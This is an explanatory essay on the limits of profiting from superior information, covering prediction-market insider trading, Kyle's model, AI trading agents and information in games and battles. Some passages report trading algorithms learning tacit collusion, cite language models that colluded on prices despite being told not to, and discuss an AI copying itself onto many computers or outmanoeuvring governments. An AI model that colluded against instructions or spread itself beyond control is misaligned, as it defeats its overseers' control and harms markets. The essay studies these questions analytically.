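| Contracts on offer | Price | Cost | Profit |
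|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 cents | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 cents | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 10,000 | 40 cents | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 cents | $8,000 | $2,000 |

Buying everything for sale costs $15,000 and earns a profit of $25,000. The first $1,000 earns 900%, but the last $8,000 earns only 25%. An insider with $15 million would make no more than one with $15,000 unless new sellers arrived. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective saw signs of this when prices jumped several hours before the June 2025 strike. The group explains that traders who buy in a hurry run out of people willing to sell cheaply and have to offer more.

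Trading volumes give a rough idea of how much money is available to insiders. Nechepurenko lists volumes of up to $89 million for contracts on Maduro and Venezuela and $269 million for the 2026 conflict between the US and Iran. Van Dyke's alleged profit and the $1.2 million made by the six wallets were each less than half a percent of the corresponding volume. These volumes overstate the money available, because much of the trading happened at other times or at prices that left little to gain, and the same contract is counted again each time it changes hands.

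Van Dyke probably hadn't reached the limit, because he put only about $35,000 into his trading account and spent nearly all of it. Spagnuolo may have come closer. Nechepurenko lists only $3 million in volume for the Google rankings, not much more than Spagnuolo alone allegedly risked, though Spagnuolo spread his bets over several markets.

Most markets are far smaller. The average political market on Polymarket had a volume of about $806,000, but the median was $26,521, and the median for all markets was $5,817. Van Dyke's alleged profit was more than 15 times the volume of the median political market. An insider who has private information about an obscure event may therefore find almost nobody to bet against.

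Insiders who take all the available profit also attract attention. Reports of unusual trading appeared soon after Maduro's capture, and prosecutors allege that Van Dyke then asked Polymarket to delete his account. Kalshi, which checks its customers' identities, opened more than 200 insider trading investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

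The $143 million that Mitts and Ofir estimate for two years averages about $680 per wallet-market pair they flagged. If a $10 billion fund had made all of those bets, they would have added about 0.7 percentage points to its annual return.

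## How prices and competitors limit an informed trader's profit

An insider on Polymarket can profit only while someone will take the other side of the bet. Share markets hold far more money, but there the insider's own orders push the price towards the value that only the insider knows. In 1985 the economist Albert Kyle worked out how much profit remains after this price movement, and much of the later theory of informed trading starts from his model.

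### One insider in Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market for one asset, such as a share, with three kinds of trader. An insider knows exactly what the share will be worth after trading ends. Uninformed traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Market makers see only the order flow, meaning total purchases minus total sales, so they can't tell which orders come from the insider. They set the price at their best estimate of the share's value based on the order flow, and break even on average.

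Suppose the share is worth d dollars more than its opening price, and market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. An insider who buys x shares then expects a profit of

x × (d − λx)

The insider's profit is highest when they buy x = d/(2λ) shares, which pushes the price halfway to the true value. Buying more would earn less, because the higher price applies to every share they buy.

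The value of λ depends on how much of the order flow is likely to come from the insider. Let σv be the standard deviation of the share's value and σu the standard deviation of uninformed order flow. If the insider buys β shares for each dollar of the gap, the market makers' best estimate rises with each share of net buying by

λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

The insider's own rule makes β equal to 1/(2λ). Solving the two equations gives λ = σv/(2σu), and the insider's average profit is

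expected profit = ½ × σv × σu

Take a share whose value has a standard deviation of $2, with uninformed order flow that has a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. Net buying of 100,000 shares raises the price by $1. If the share opens at $50 and the insider knows it is worth $54, the choices look like this:

| Shares the insider buys | Expected price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $51 | $300,000 |
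| 200,000 | $52 | $400,000 |
| 300,000 | $53 | $300,000 |
| 400,000 | $54 | $0 |

A $4 gap is unusually large. Averaged over all possible values of the share, the insider's profit is ½ × $2 × 100,000, or $100,000.

The formula does not include the insider's capital, so having ten times as much money would not raise the profit. All of the profit comes from uninformed traders' losses. If those traders trade twice as much, the insider can hide orders twice as large and earn twice as much.

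An insider who can spread orders over the whole day earns exactly double, or $200,000 in the example. Buying in many small pieces means paying each price on the way up instead of the final price for everything. By the end of the day, the price then reflects everything the insider knows, compared with half of it when there is a single round of trading. (The newswire hackers' trades had a smaller effect, moving only about 15% of the usual overnight response into prices early.)

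Kyle's insider does not mind risk, can borrow freely and has no fear of prosecution, so a real insider would probably trade less and earn less. But the market makers in the model always allow for an insider, and if they did not, they would move the price less and the insider could earn more.

### The ceiling on better forecasts

Most informed traders have only a clue about the value. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the profit of a single trader whose signal equals the true value plus random noise. Their formula amounts to

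expected profit = ½ × r × σv × σu

where r is the correlation between the signal and the value. The earlier correlations for earnings announcements give a rough idea of what different information would be worth in the example:

| What the trader knows | Correlation | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings surprise | 0.22 | $22,000 |
| Surprise and a trained AI model's reading of the earnings call | 0.41–0.44 | $41,000–$44,000 |
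| The exact value | 1 | $100,000 |

A weak signal is worth more than its R-squared suggests, since a trader whose signal explains only 5% of the variance earns 22% of the maximum profit. But a trader with perfect knowledge would earn less than two and a half times as much as one using the AI model's reading, and no amount of computing power can raise the profit beyond that. To earn more, a trader has to find other shares to trade.

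### Several traders with the same information

Competition reduces the profit much faster than noise does. If N insiders all know the exact value and trade independently, Dridi and Germain's formula gives each of them

expected profit per insider = σv × σu / ((N + 1) × √N)

In the example, this works out as follows:

| Insiders | Profit for each | Profit for all of them | Share of their information in the price |
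|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $47,100 | $94,300 | 67% |
| 5 | $14,900 | $74,500 | 83% |
| 10 | $5,700 | $57,500 | 91% |
| 100 | $198 | $19,800 | 99% |

Each insider ignores how their own orders worsen the price for the others, so together they buy more than a single insider would. With 100 insiders, each earns about 1/500 of what one would earn alone.

These figures are for one round of trading. Over many rounds, a lone insider can trade gradually, but insiders with rivals have to trade quickly. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) summarises a 1992 result by Holden and Subrahmanyam, who found that as few as two insiders with the same information trade so aggressively that the market becomes extremely deep almost immediately. Their orders soon stop moving the price much because it already reflects nearly everything they know.

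Traders do better if their signals differ. Suppose ten traders each have a signal with a correlation of 0.47 with the share's value, and their errors are independent. By Dridi and Germain's formulas, each would earn about $7,500, or 30% more than if all ten knew the exact value. Noise makes each trader more cautious, so the price adjusts less. Any one of them would still earn more by getting a better signal if the others' signals stayed the same, but they would all earn less if every signal improved.

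The same could happen when competing firms all buy better AI models. If they use the same model, their forecasts may also become more alike, which would move them closer to the case of identical signals. A trader with an exclusive fact, such as the investor who learned about a supplier's orders, doesn't face this problem until someone else finds out.

### Why some reward has to remain

If competition removed all of an informed trader's profit, nobody would pay to collect information, and prices could not reflect it. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) concludes that prices can reflect costly information only partly. The paper calls this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices stay wrong by just enough to pay people for collecting information.

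Suppose, for example, that learning the share's value in Kyle's market costs $5,000. Eleven traders will find it worthwhile, because each then earns about $5,025 from trading. A twelfth would reduce each trader's profit to about $4,440, less than the cost. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the number of informed traders rises to 53, each earning about $509, and the price reflects 98% of the information, up from 92%.

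The remaining profit therefore mostly covers the cost of the research. Traders who pay the going rate for information make almost nothing after that cost, whether it is $5,000 or $500. They make more only if they get the information for less than their rivals pay, or have information that rivals cannot buy. This would be consistent with tests in which AI agents trading on public news earned no measurable alpha.

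### When rivals also have better AI

Shimao applies similar reasoning to computing power. The model has many small investors who all see the same public records, but some have AI that can extract more from them. Each also has a private clue. For an investor who trades optimally,

value of extra computation = (1/γ) × I(payoff; M | p, s, F)

Here γ is the investor's risk aversion and M is what the extra computation extracts from public records. I is how much M reduces uncertainty about the payoff for someone who already has the price p, the private clue s and a simpler analysis F. When all the variables are normally distributed, I is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the payoff's variance before the extra computation to its variance afterward.

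Suppose extra computation cuts the variance from 4 to 3. That computation is worth ½ × ln(4/3)/γ, or about 0.144/γ. If rivals run the same analysis and trade on it, anyone watching the price might start from a variance of 3.3 instead of 4. The same computation would then be worth only about 0.048/γ, a third as much.

In Shimao's simulated markets with neural networks, the benefit of upgrading fell 44% as adoption spread, from 0.0213 to 0.0119 units of money. In a simpler market with an exact solution, it fell 56%. The benefit stayed above zero in both cases, though the simulated results average only three training runs.

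Part of the benefit went to investors who had not upgraded. As more investors upgraded, seeing the current price improved forecasts by 12.4% more than before for an observer with a simple model, but by 6.8% less for an observer with an advanced model. Real data show a similar difference. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings results, adding the share price, market value and latest monthly return reduced a simple model's squared error by 0.60%, but a richer model's by only 0.14%.

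Better analysis of public records also makes private clues less valuable. If a forecaster's error without the clue has variance P and the clue's error has variance ν, the clue should get a weight of P/(P + ν) in the forecast. Better analysis lowers P, which lowers the weight.

In Shimao's experiment with GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the private clue was a fictional research note. It predicted an earnings surprise of either −0.8 or +0.8, with a stated standard error of 0.7. Dividing the difference between a model's two forecasts by 1.6 gives the weight it put on the note:

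| Public data supplied | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | 0.705 | 0.684 |
| Accounts and past share returns | 0.749 | 0.707 |

With past returns included, the newer model gave the note less weight than the older model did in 42 of the 50 cases. This fits the theory if the newer model learned more from the public data. But both models gave the note more weight after they received the returns, when the extra public data should have reduced that weight. Perhaps the returns showed that some companies were volatile, which lowered the models' confidence in their own forecasts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a small difference between the two models than of the general rule that more public data reduces the note's weight.

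### Rivals that misread the price

Competition removes an insider's profit only if other traders can infer what the insider knows from the insider's orders. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Three agents took turns trading a prediction-market contract. Each knew part of the answer, and together they knew all of it.

In the easiest version, each agent knew whether one of three statements was true, and the contract paid out if at least two were. All three were true. The first agent, knowing that its statement is true, should move the price to 75%. The second can infer from that price that the first agent's statement is true and, knowing that its own is too, move the price to 100%.

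In the hardest version, each agent knew the other two agents' facts but not its own, and the contract paid out only if exactly two were true. All three were true again, so the contract did not pay out. The first agent sees two true facts and should set the price at 50%, because the outcome depends on its own fact. The others can then infer that the first agent did not see two false facts, because the price would have been zero. The second agent also sees two true facts and should leave the price at 50%.

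The third agent can now work out the answer. If the third agent's fact were false, the second agent would have seen one true fact and one false one. The second agent could then have inferred from the first agent's price that its own fact was true, and would have moved the price to 100%. It did not, so the third agent's fact must be true and the contract is worthless.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The median final price of the correct outcome was almost 100% in the two easier versions, 73% in the third, and 50% in the hardest, which is no better than chance. Letting the agents post public comments, running the markets for longer, and instructing the agents to plan ahead each made no measurable difference.

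In April, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but failed about as often in the hardest one. When they failed there, their prices tended to stay near 50% instead of moving close to the wrong answer. Stronger models have come out since and might do better.

People also have trouble reasoning about what others know, and Galanis cites evidence that few manage more than two steps of it. He also cites a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets with human traders, which found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of the private information. An insider whose orders are hard to interpret may therefore keep an advantage for longer than in models where rivals are perfectly rational.

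More capable agents earned more in Galanis's markets, but an agent's profit fell as the average capability of its group rose. The agents' total profit in each market depended only on the opening price, the final price and the outcome, so for a given final price, one agent could earn more only if the others earned less.

The rules of the market also affect how much traders gain from a better model. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which Claude agents read news reports and traded for clients. When the market paid its news monitor for new evidence, clients of the stronger model, Sonnet, earned 12.5 units more per episode than clients of the weaker one, Haiku. When the market paid for every report, including repeats, the difference was 2.9 units, within the margin of error. The test covered only six simulated worlds.

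### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Insiders could earn more by agreeing to trade less. If ten insiders in Kyle's market together traded as a single insider would, each would earn $10,000, compared with about $5,700 if they competed. But each would be tempted to cheat, because if the other nine kept to the agreement and market makers did not change their pricing, the tenth could earn about $30,000 by trading more.

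*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple trading algorithms can solve this problem without communicating. Its simulations replaced the insiders in a repeated version of Kyle's market with programs that learn by trial and error which orders earn the most. The programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than theory predicts for traders who compete.

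The programs came to limit their trading in two ways. In some markets, they learned to trade cautiously until the price suggested that someone was trading too much, and then to trade aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable for any program to break the pattern. In others, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck tended to stop trying large orders, and all the programs benefited when they all did this.

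Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there was none. The distinction matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but the name doesn't change the algorithms' profits.

High profits do not prove collusion either. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) studies two informed traders who don't know how much uninformed trading to expect. This uncertainty leads colluding traders to cut their orders sharply, and by more than competing traders do, because each colluding trader considers how its orders hurt the other. When the uncertainty is large enough, one competing trader can expect to earn more than both colluding traders combined.

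It is unclear how well cautious trading would hold up in a real market, where a new firm can enter at any time and take the larger profit. The programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study were also much simpler than language models. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models colluded on prices even when told not to, but those models were pricing products, a setting where rivals are easier to watch.

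### Could an AI earn 2% a day?

Some people who expect AI to transform finance have suggested that an advanced system could earn 2% a day by anticipating other traders. With 252 trading days in a year, $1 million would grow like this:

| After | Wealth at 2% a day |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $147 million |
| 2 years | $21.6 billion |
| 3 years | $3.2 trillion |
| 4 years | $467 trillion |

The last figure is several times the value of all the world's listed shares. Even at the end of the third year, the system would have to take about $62 billion from other traders in a single day.

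For a small account, though, 2% a day is conceivable. It requires a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.2, or about 3.2 annualized, as in the earlier Kelly example. Some strategies have come close to that ratio before trading costs. The start-up founder whose AI made $2 million on Kalshi averaged about 5% a day, but $2 million is a very small amount in financial markets.

An AI system could probably raise the limit on its total profit by running more copies of itself to look for other mispriced stocks, instead of continuing to push up the price of one. But its profit in each additional market is limited too. If it knew the exact value of 1,000 stocks like the one in Kyle's example every day and had no rivals, it could earn at most about $100 million a day from a single round of trading in each.

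If the system started with $1 million and earned 2% a day, it would reach that limit after about 430 trading days, when it had $5 billion. Extra capital would then add nothing to its daily profit. After three years it would have about $38 billion, which is about 1% of what it would have had if it had kept earning 2% a day. The total would be lower with competitors and higher with more or larger markets.

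### Funds and speed traders that kept their edge

A few firms have kept a trading edge for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition removes it quickly. The best-known example is the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. It made more than $100 billion in trading profits. Zuckerman reports that Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, told a friend they were right on only 50.75% of their trades.

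Luck cannot plausibly explain Medallion's record. It shows that a firm can stay ahead of its rivals for 30 years if it keeps its methods secret and continues to improve them. But the fund's average return works out at about 0.2% a day, a tenth of the 2% claim, and the firm did not let profits compound. It closed the fund to outsiders and paid out profits to keep it at around $10 billion in later years, because a larger fund would have moved prices too much.

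Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, which hold shares for longer and can take far more money, but their results have been much more ordinary. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76%, while the largest of the outside funds lost about 19%. Renaissance could not reproduce Medallion's returns at a larger scale, even with many of the same researchers and much of the same data.

Speed traders are another strong counterexample. As Chen and colleagues put it, "what the market pays for is speed". When the price of S&P 500 futures changes in Chicago, the price of a fund tracking the same index in New York should change too, and the first firm to react can trade at the old price. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim reported in 2015 that the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Competition shortened the opportunities but hardly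 changed the profit on each one, and the economists estimated the total profit from this pair of assets at about $75 million a year.

The fastest firms also take most of the profit. In a 2022 study of the London Stock Exchange, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found that six firms won more than 80% of such races. They estimated that these races were worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, or about $20 million per trading day. That would be a 2% daily return on $1 billion.

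Larger trading firms earn more by combining speed with forecasting and market making. Jane Street, one of the most profitable, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, or about $81 million per trading day. That would be a 2% daily return on only about $4 billion. An AI system that matched the whole firm would be extremely profitable, but it could not keep doubling its money every seven weeks.

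These firms have exclusive advantages that a better forecasting model alone would not provide, such as fast connections, cheap execution and years of private trading data. An AI system with all of these and better forecasts might take much of their profit. It would gain far more if it could also create new kinds of trade, and Kyle's model does not limit how many there are.

### Information that pays off late

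In all these examples, the information pays off within a day or so. It would be worth much less if the price took years to adjust. Suppose a trader knows that a share is 10% too cheap, and the share's returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year. If the price corrects tomorrow, the trader gains 10%, while other news typically moves the price by about 1.3%. If the correction takes five years, the gain is about 1.9% a year, and other news typically moves the price by 45% over that time, so the trader would make money only about 59% of the time.

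A debate about interest rates shows how hard it can be to profit from a correct belief about the distant future. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within the next 30 to 50 years. Their argument rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × economic growth

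Here θ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their spending steady over time. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they lend less and interest rates rise. Impatience includes the chance of dying, so expecting a catastrophe should also raise rates. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some people expect from AI implies 31%.

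Actual rates were far below that. The 30-year real rate in the US ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. They estimated that if markets were wrong, investors could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone by betting that rates would rise.

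Critics of the argument reply that nobody could collect most of that money in time for it to be useful. If an investor knows that AI will soon kill everyone or make everyone extremely rich, a bet that pays out afterwards is worth almost nothing to them. Selling the bet the day before would bring in little, because any buyer would face the same problem, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The bet pays off in time only if interest rates rise beforehand, which would require many millions of people to save less. Even the richest investor cannot spend enough to move rates alone.

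If the critics are right, low interest rates are weak evidence about what the best-informed investors believe. Higher rates would also be inconclusive. The US 30-year real rate rose to roughly 2.5% in 2025, but government borrowing could explain the rise as easily as AI could.

The critics' argument depends on money losing its value for everyone. Investors who think property will still matter after advanced AI arrives have a reason to bet on its arrival now, and they can choose assets that respond sooner than interest rates do. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, rose about ninefold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2024 as its sales grew. People who had bought them expecting rapid progress in AI made money as soon as other investors began to expect it too, before AI had transformed the economy.

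## Whether better information wins strategic contests

An informed trader can win only the money that others are willing to risk. The limits on market profits may not apply to companies, political parties and armies, because they compete for things that nobody has offered for sale.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. One is strategizing, a combination of planning, forecasting and analysis that he thinks would help the AI reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. He adds that such an AI would not choose a plan that people today could foresee failing. On this view, an AI could outmanoeuvre a government by seeing further ahead, as a chess program does when it beats a person.

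### How far ahead anyone can see

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will become far better than people at many kinds of work, but they expect its advantage to shrink as plans extend further into the future.

Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting. Complex models easily beat simple ones for the next few days, but no model does much better than the seasonal average for a day several months away. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Measuring it a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days. Barak and Edelman think business and politics are similarly unpredictable, because they depend on many people who are themselves hard to predict.

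They also argue that an AI strategist would face people with their own AI. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing against one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will increase market share, and the chief executive can check whether it does. An AI chief executive might have a plan that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, makes sense only to someone who has worked through a huge number of possible replies, so the company's board would have to trust it blindly.

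Barak and Edelman argue that leadership depends on more than processing information, and they cite the Swedish army's entrance tests as evidence. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, though they earned a third as much as the chief executives. If this ability were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

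The test scores are weak evidence, because a job that requires many qualities rarely goes to the person who is best at one of them. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten unrelated qualities. Someone who is 3 standard deviations above average overall would typically be 3/√10, or about 0.95, standard deviations above average in each. The Swedish executives' scores are close to that, so intelligence could matter as much as any other quality. The scores are also weak evidence about abilities far beyond the human range.

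### Why a small lead might be enough

Critics in the online discussion of the essay argued that even if foresight has a limit, people may still be far from it. One critic also rejected the comparison with weather because temperatures fluctuate around an average, while wealth and technology have grown for centuries, so an early lead in them can last. Barak replied that simple rules capture most of the predictable trend and that the rest is noise. Neither side offered measurements that would settle the question.

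Another reply is that a strategist only has to predict further ahead than the opponent. One critic imagines an army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. If errors double every two days, that lead requires measurements only about 1.4 times as accurate. The Allies had a similar advantage in June 1944. Their forecasters, who had more weather reports from the Atlantic, predicted a break in the storms on 6 June, and the Allies landed in Normandy that day. The German forecasters expected the bad weather to continue, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the coastal defences, had gone home for his wife's birthday. But the Allies also had thousands of ships and control of the air, without which a better forecast would have been of little use.

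Critics also point out that an AI could be dangerous without long-range foresight. If it was no better than people at strategy but much better at hacking, it could choose short, simple plans, such as copying itself onto as many computers as possible. Barak expects defenders to have equally good hacking tools. This reply is weaker if the defenders' AI doesn't reliably do what they want, or if they can't specify exactly what it should protect.

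This debate is mostly about who reasons better from the same facts. Privileged information can make long-range prediction unnecessary, because an opponent may already have written down their plans for next week, and someone with access can read them instead of forecasting them.

### When information hurts the person who has it

A decision-maker who has no opponent never expects to lose by getting free information, provided they interpret it correctly. Suppose one of two valleys contains ore worth $6 million, and a mining company can drill in only one. If each valley is equally likely, guessing earns $3 million on average. A reliable survey raises that to $6 million. In general,

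value of information = average payoff of the best choice after each signal − payoff of the best choice without a signal

This can't be negative, because the company could ignore the survey. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result. If one source of information is a blurred version of another, every decision-maker does at least as well with the clearer one, whatever their goals.

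Now suppose a second company watches where the first one drills before choosing a valley. If both find the ore, competition cuts their profits to $2 million each. The table gives profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit first:

| First company drills in | Second company picks the same valley | Second company picks the other valley |
|---|---|---|
| The valley with ore | 2, 2 | 6, 0 |
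| The empty valley | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |

If neither company knows where the ore is, the second company expects $3 million from drilling in the other valley and $1 million from following the first company, so it picks the other valley. Each company then expects $3 million.

If the second company knows that the first has a survey, it will follow the first to the ore, and each will earn $2 million. For the first company, that is $1 million less than without the survey. Promising to ignore the survey wouldn't help, because if the second company believed the promise, the first could make $6 million by breaking it. But if the first company keeps the survey secret, the second will pick the other valley as before, and the first will earn the full $6 million, $3 million more than without the survey.

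This loss can't occur when one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in two-player poker. In such games, a player who uses information well never expects to do worse for having it, even if the opponent knows they have it. Wars are only partly like this, since both sides can lose.

Even in such a contest, information can be worth almost nothing if using it reveals it to the opponent. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s. Suppose a smuggler knows which of two mountain passes is open. The guards don't know, and can watch only one pass each night. On a single trip, the smuggler takes the open pass and gets through half the time, compared with a quarter for someone who has to guess.

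But if the guards learn each morning which pass the smuggler tried, though not whether the trip succeeded, a smuggler who always uses the open pass will soon find guards there every night. Over a very long series of trips, the smuggler's best strategy is then to pick a pass at random each night and get through a quarter of the time, the same as a smuggler who knew nothing. Codebreakers face a similar problem whenever they act on a decoded message.

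### Mahjong and StarCraft

In games with hidden information, researchers can change what a program sees and measure how much better it plays. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for four-player Japanese mahjong, in which players hide their tiles from one another. The program saw only what a person in its seat would see. Over 5,760 games on the online platform Tenhou, it earned a long-run rating of 8.74, compared with 7.46 for a group of top human players.

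Those ratings make the gap look larger than it is. Tenhou calculates them as

rating = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / last places − 2

so a small change in the number of last places has a large effect. Suphx came first in 29.3% of its games and last in 18.7%, while the top humans came first in 28.0% and last in 20.5%. A program with a higher rank than 99.99% of Tenhou's players still finished last in nearly one game in five, largely because so much depends on which tiles each player draws.

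Li and colleagues also trained a version that could see everyone's tiles and those still to be drawn. They call it far stronger than the normal program but give no rating for it, so the paper doesn't show how much perfect information helps in mahjong. They used it mainly for training, gradually hiding the extra tiles until it had only normal information. The resulting program played better than one trained without the extra tiles. Training a normal program to imitate the version that saw every tile worked poorly, presumably because many of its moves make sense only to a player who can see everything.

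StarCraft II is a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time, and generally see enemy units only when their own units are nearby. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the program could see the details of every visible unit on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. A new version that had to use a camera then lost to Grzegorz Komincz, one of the two professionals, but they played only one game and the new version had trained for only seven days. In DeepMind's internal ratings, it was almost level with a version that had the wider view.

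Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of the camera more carefully. Against the game's built-in opponent, versions that had learned only by imitating people won 96% of games with the wider view and 87% with the camera. The finished program used the camera and had a limit on how fast it could act, but still ranked above 99.8% of human players.

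The study's figures allow a rough comparison between the wider view and skill. In StarCraft's rating system,

chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating)/568)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. By this formula, an improvement from 87% to 96% is worth about 350 rating points. Training the imitators further, by having them play against other versions of the program, raised their average rating from 3,699 to about 6,050, a gain of 2,350 points. The extra skill was therefore worth six or seven times as much as the wider view. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes games between rated players, and the wider view didn't reveal the enemy's hidden units. Seeing those would probably have been worth much more.

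Like Suphx, AlphaStar became better by practising with information that it would not have in a real game. Vinyals and colleagues let the part of the program that estimated its chance of winning see the opponent's side during training. Programs trained this way won 82% of their test games, compared with 22% for those trained without that information.

AlphaStar is also relevant to Barak and Edelman's argument that AI is hard to train for long-term goals. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a program has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps but only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. AlphaStar takes thousands of actions in a game and learned mainly from whether it won. It avoided many dead ends by starting with human strategies, and each agent in the first version played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft. Nobody can fight a real war or run a real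 company that many times for practice, so an AI strategist would need a realistic simulation to train in.

Opponents may also find weaknesses once they know who they are playing. The finished AlphaStar played anonymously, so its rating doesn't show how well it would do against people who had studied it. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement of the finished program, Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

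### Crete and Midway

In spring 1941, British codebreakers read German air force messages about a planned airborne attack on the Greek island of Crete. By 6 May they knew the main landing areas and that the Germans expected to be ready on 17 May. General Bernard Freyberg had about 42,000 Allied troops to defend the island against 22,000 Germans. German military intelligence had wrongly reported only 5,000 British troops on Crete.

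The Germans attacked on 20 May and had taken none of their objectives by nightfall. One German battalion lost 400 of its 600 men that day. That night, the officer defending Maleme airfield lost contact with his western companies, assumed that the Germans had overrun them, and withdrew from the hill above the airfield. German planes then began landing reinforcements at Maleme. Freyberg's counter-attack started late and failed in daylight under German air attack. The Allies lost the island within two weeks.

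The decoded messages could not make up for what the defenders lacked. In mid-May they had about a dozen working aircraft against about 600 German bombers and fighters. Many of their troops had escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy weapons. The officer at Maleme also knew less about his own companies than Freyberg knew about the German plan.

Secrecy and doubt made the messages harder to use. London passed the messages off as reports from a spy in Athens to hide that Britain was reading German codes. As late as 3 May, Winston Churchill thought the attack might be a decoy. Freyberg wanted to make the airfields unusable, but his superiors in Egypt overruled him. His son later wrote that Freyberg was also forbidden to strengthen the defences at Maleme in case this exposed the source. The historian Antony Beevor argues instead that Freyberg misread a decoded message and expected a much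 larger sea landing. Fear of such a landing did keep some troops out of the counter-attack.

The information still had some value. German casualties were so high that Hitler became reluctant to approve any more large airborne attacks.

A year later, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii learned that Japan was about to attack a place it called "AF" in its messages. They suspected that this was Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. To check, they had the base announce by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. They soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water.

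Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, sent his three available aircraft carriers to wait north-east of Midway. On 4 June 1942, American planes fatally damaged all four carriers in the Japanese attack force, and the US lost one of its own. Without the decoded messages, the American carriers would probably have been too far away to take part in the opening battle.

Luck helped too. The American torpedo planes attacked first but sank nothing, and most of them were lost. The leader of one group of dive-bombers had trouble finding the Japanese fleet until he spotted a lone destroyer and followed its course. Dive-bombers then wrecked three Japanese carriers within minutes.

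Nimitz had advantages that Freyberg lacked. Including the planes based on Midway, he had at least as many aircraft as the Japanese carriers. His codebreakers had tested their main conclusion, and he trusted them despite doubts in Washington. He could move his ships across the open ocean without the Japanese noticing, while German planes could watch and bomb Freyberg's troops as they moved.

Two months before the Battle of Crete, the British navy had used decoded messages without revealing that it could read them. After learning that an Italian fleet was about to sail, it sent a reconnaissance plane for the Italians to see, so they would think the plane had found them. In the Battle of Cape Matapan that followed, the British sank three heavy cruisers and two destroyers. About 2,300 Italians died, compared with three on the Allied side.

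These cases show how information can help a side win or fail to, but not how often each happens. Historians tend to write about battles in which codebreaking had dramatic results, and Nimitz might have lost at Midway with the same information.

### How strategy differs from trading

Some of the problems that traders face also occur in strategic contests. Knowing an enemy's plan doesn't reveal how the enemy will respond if the plan fails, just as knowing an earnings figure doesn't reveal how investors will react. An army's movements can reveal what its commanders know, as an insider's trading orders can. A general without aircraft, like a trader without capital, may be unable to act on good information.

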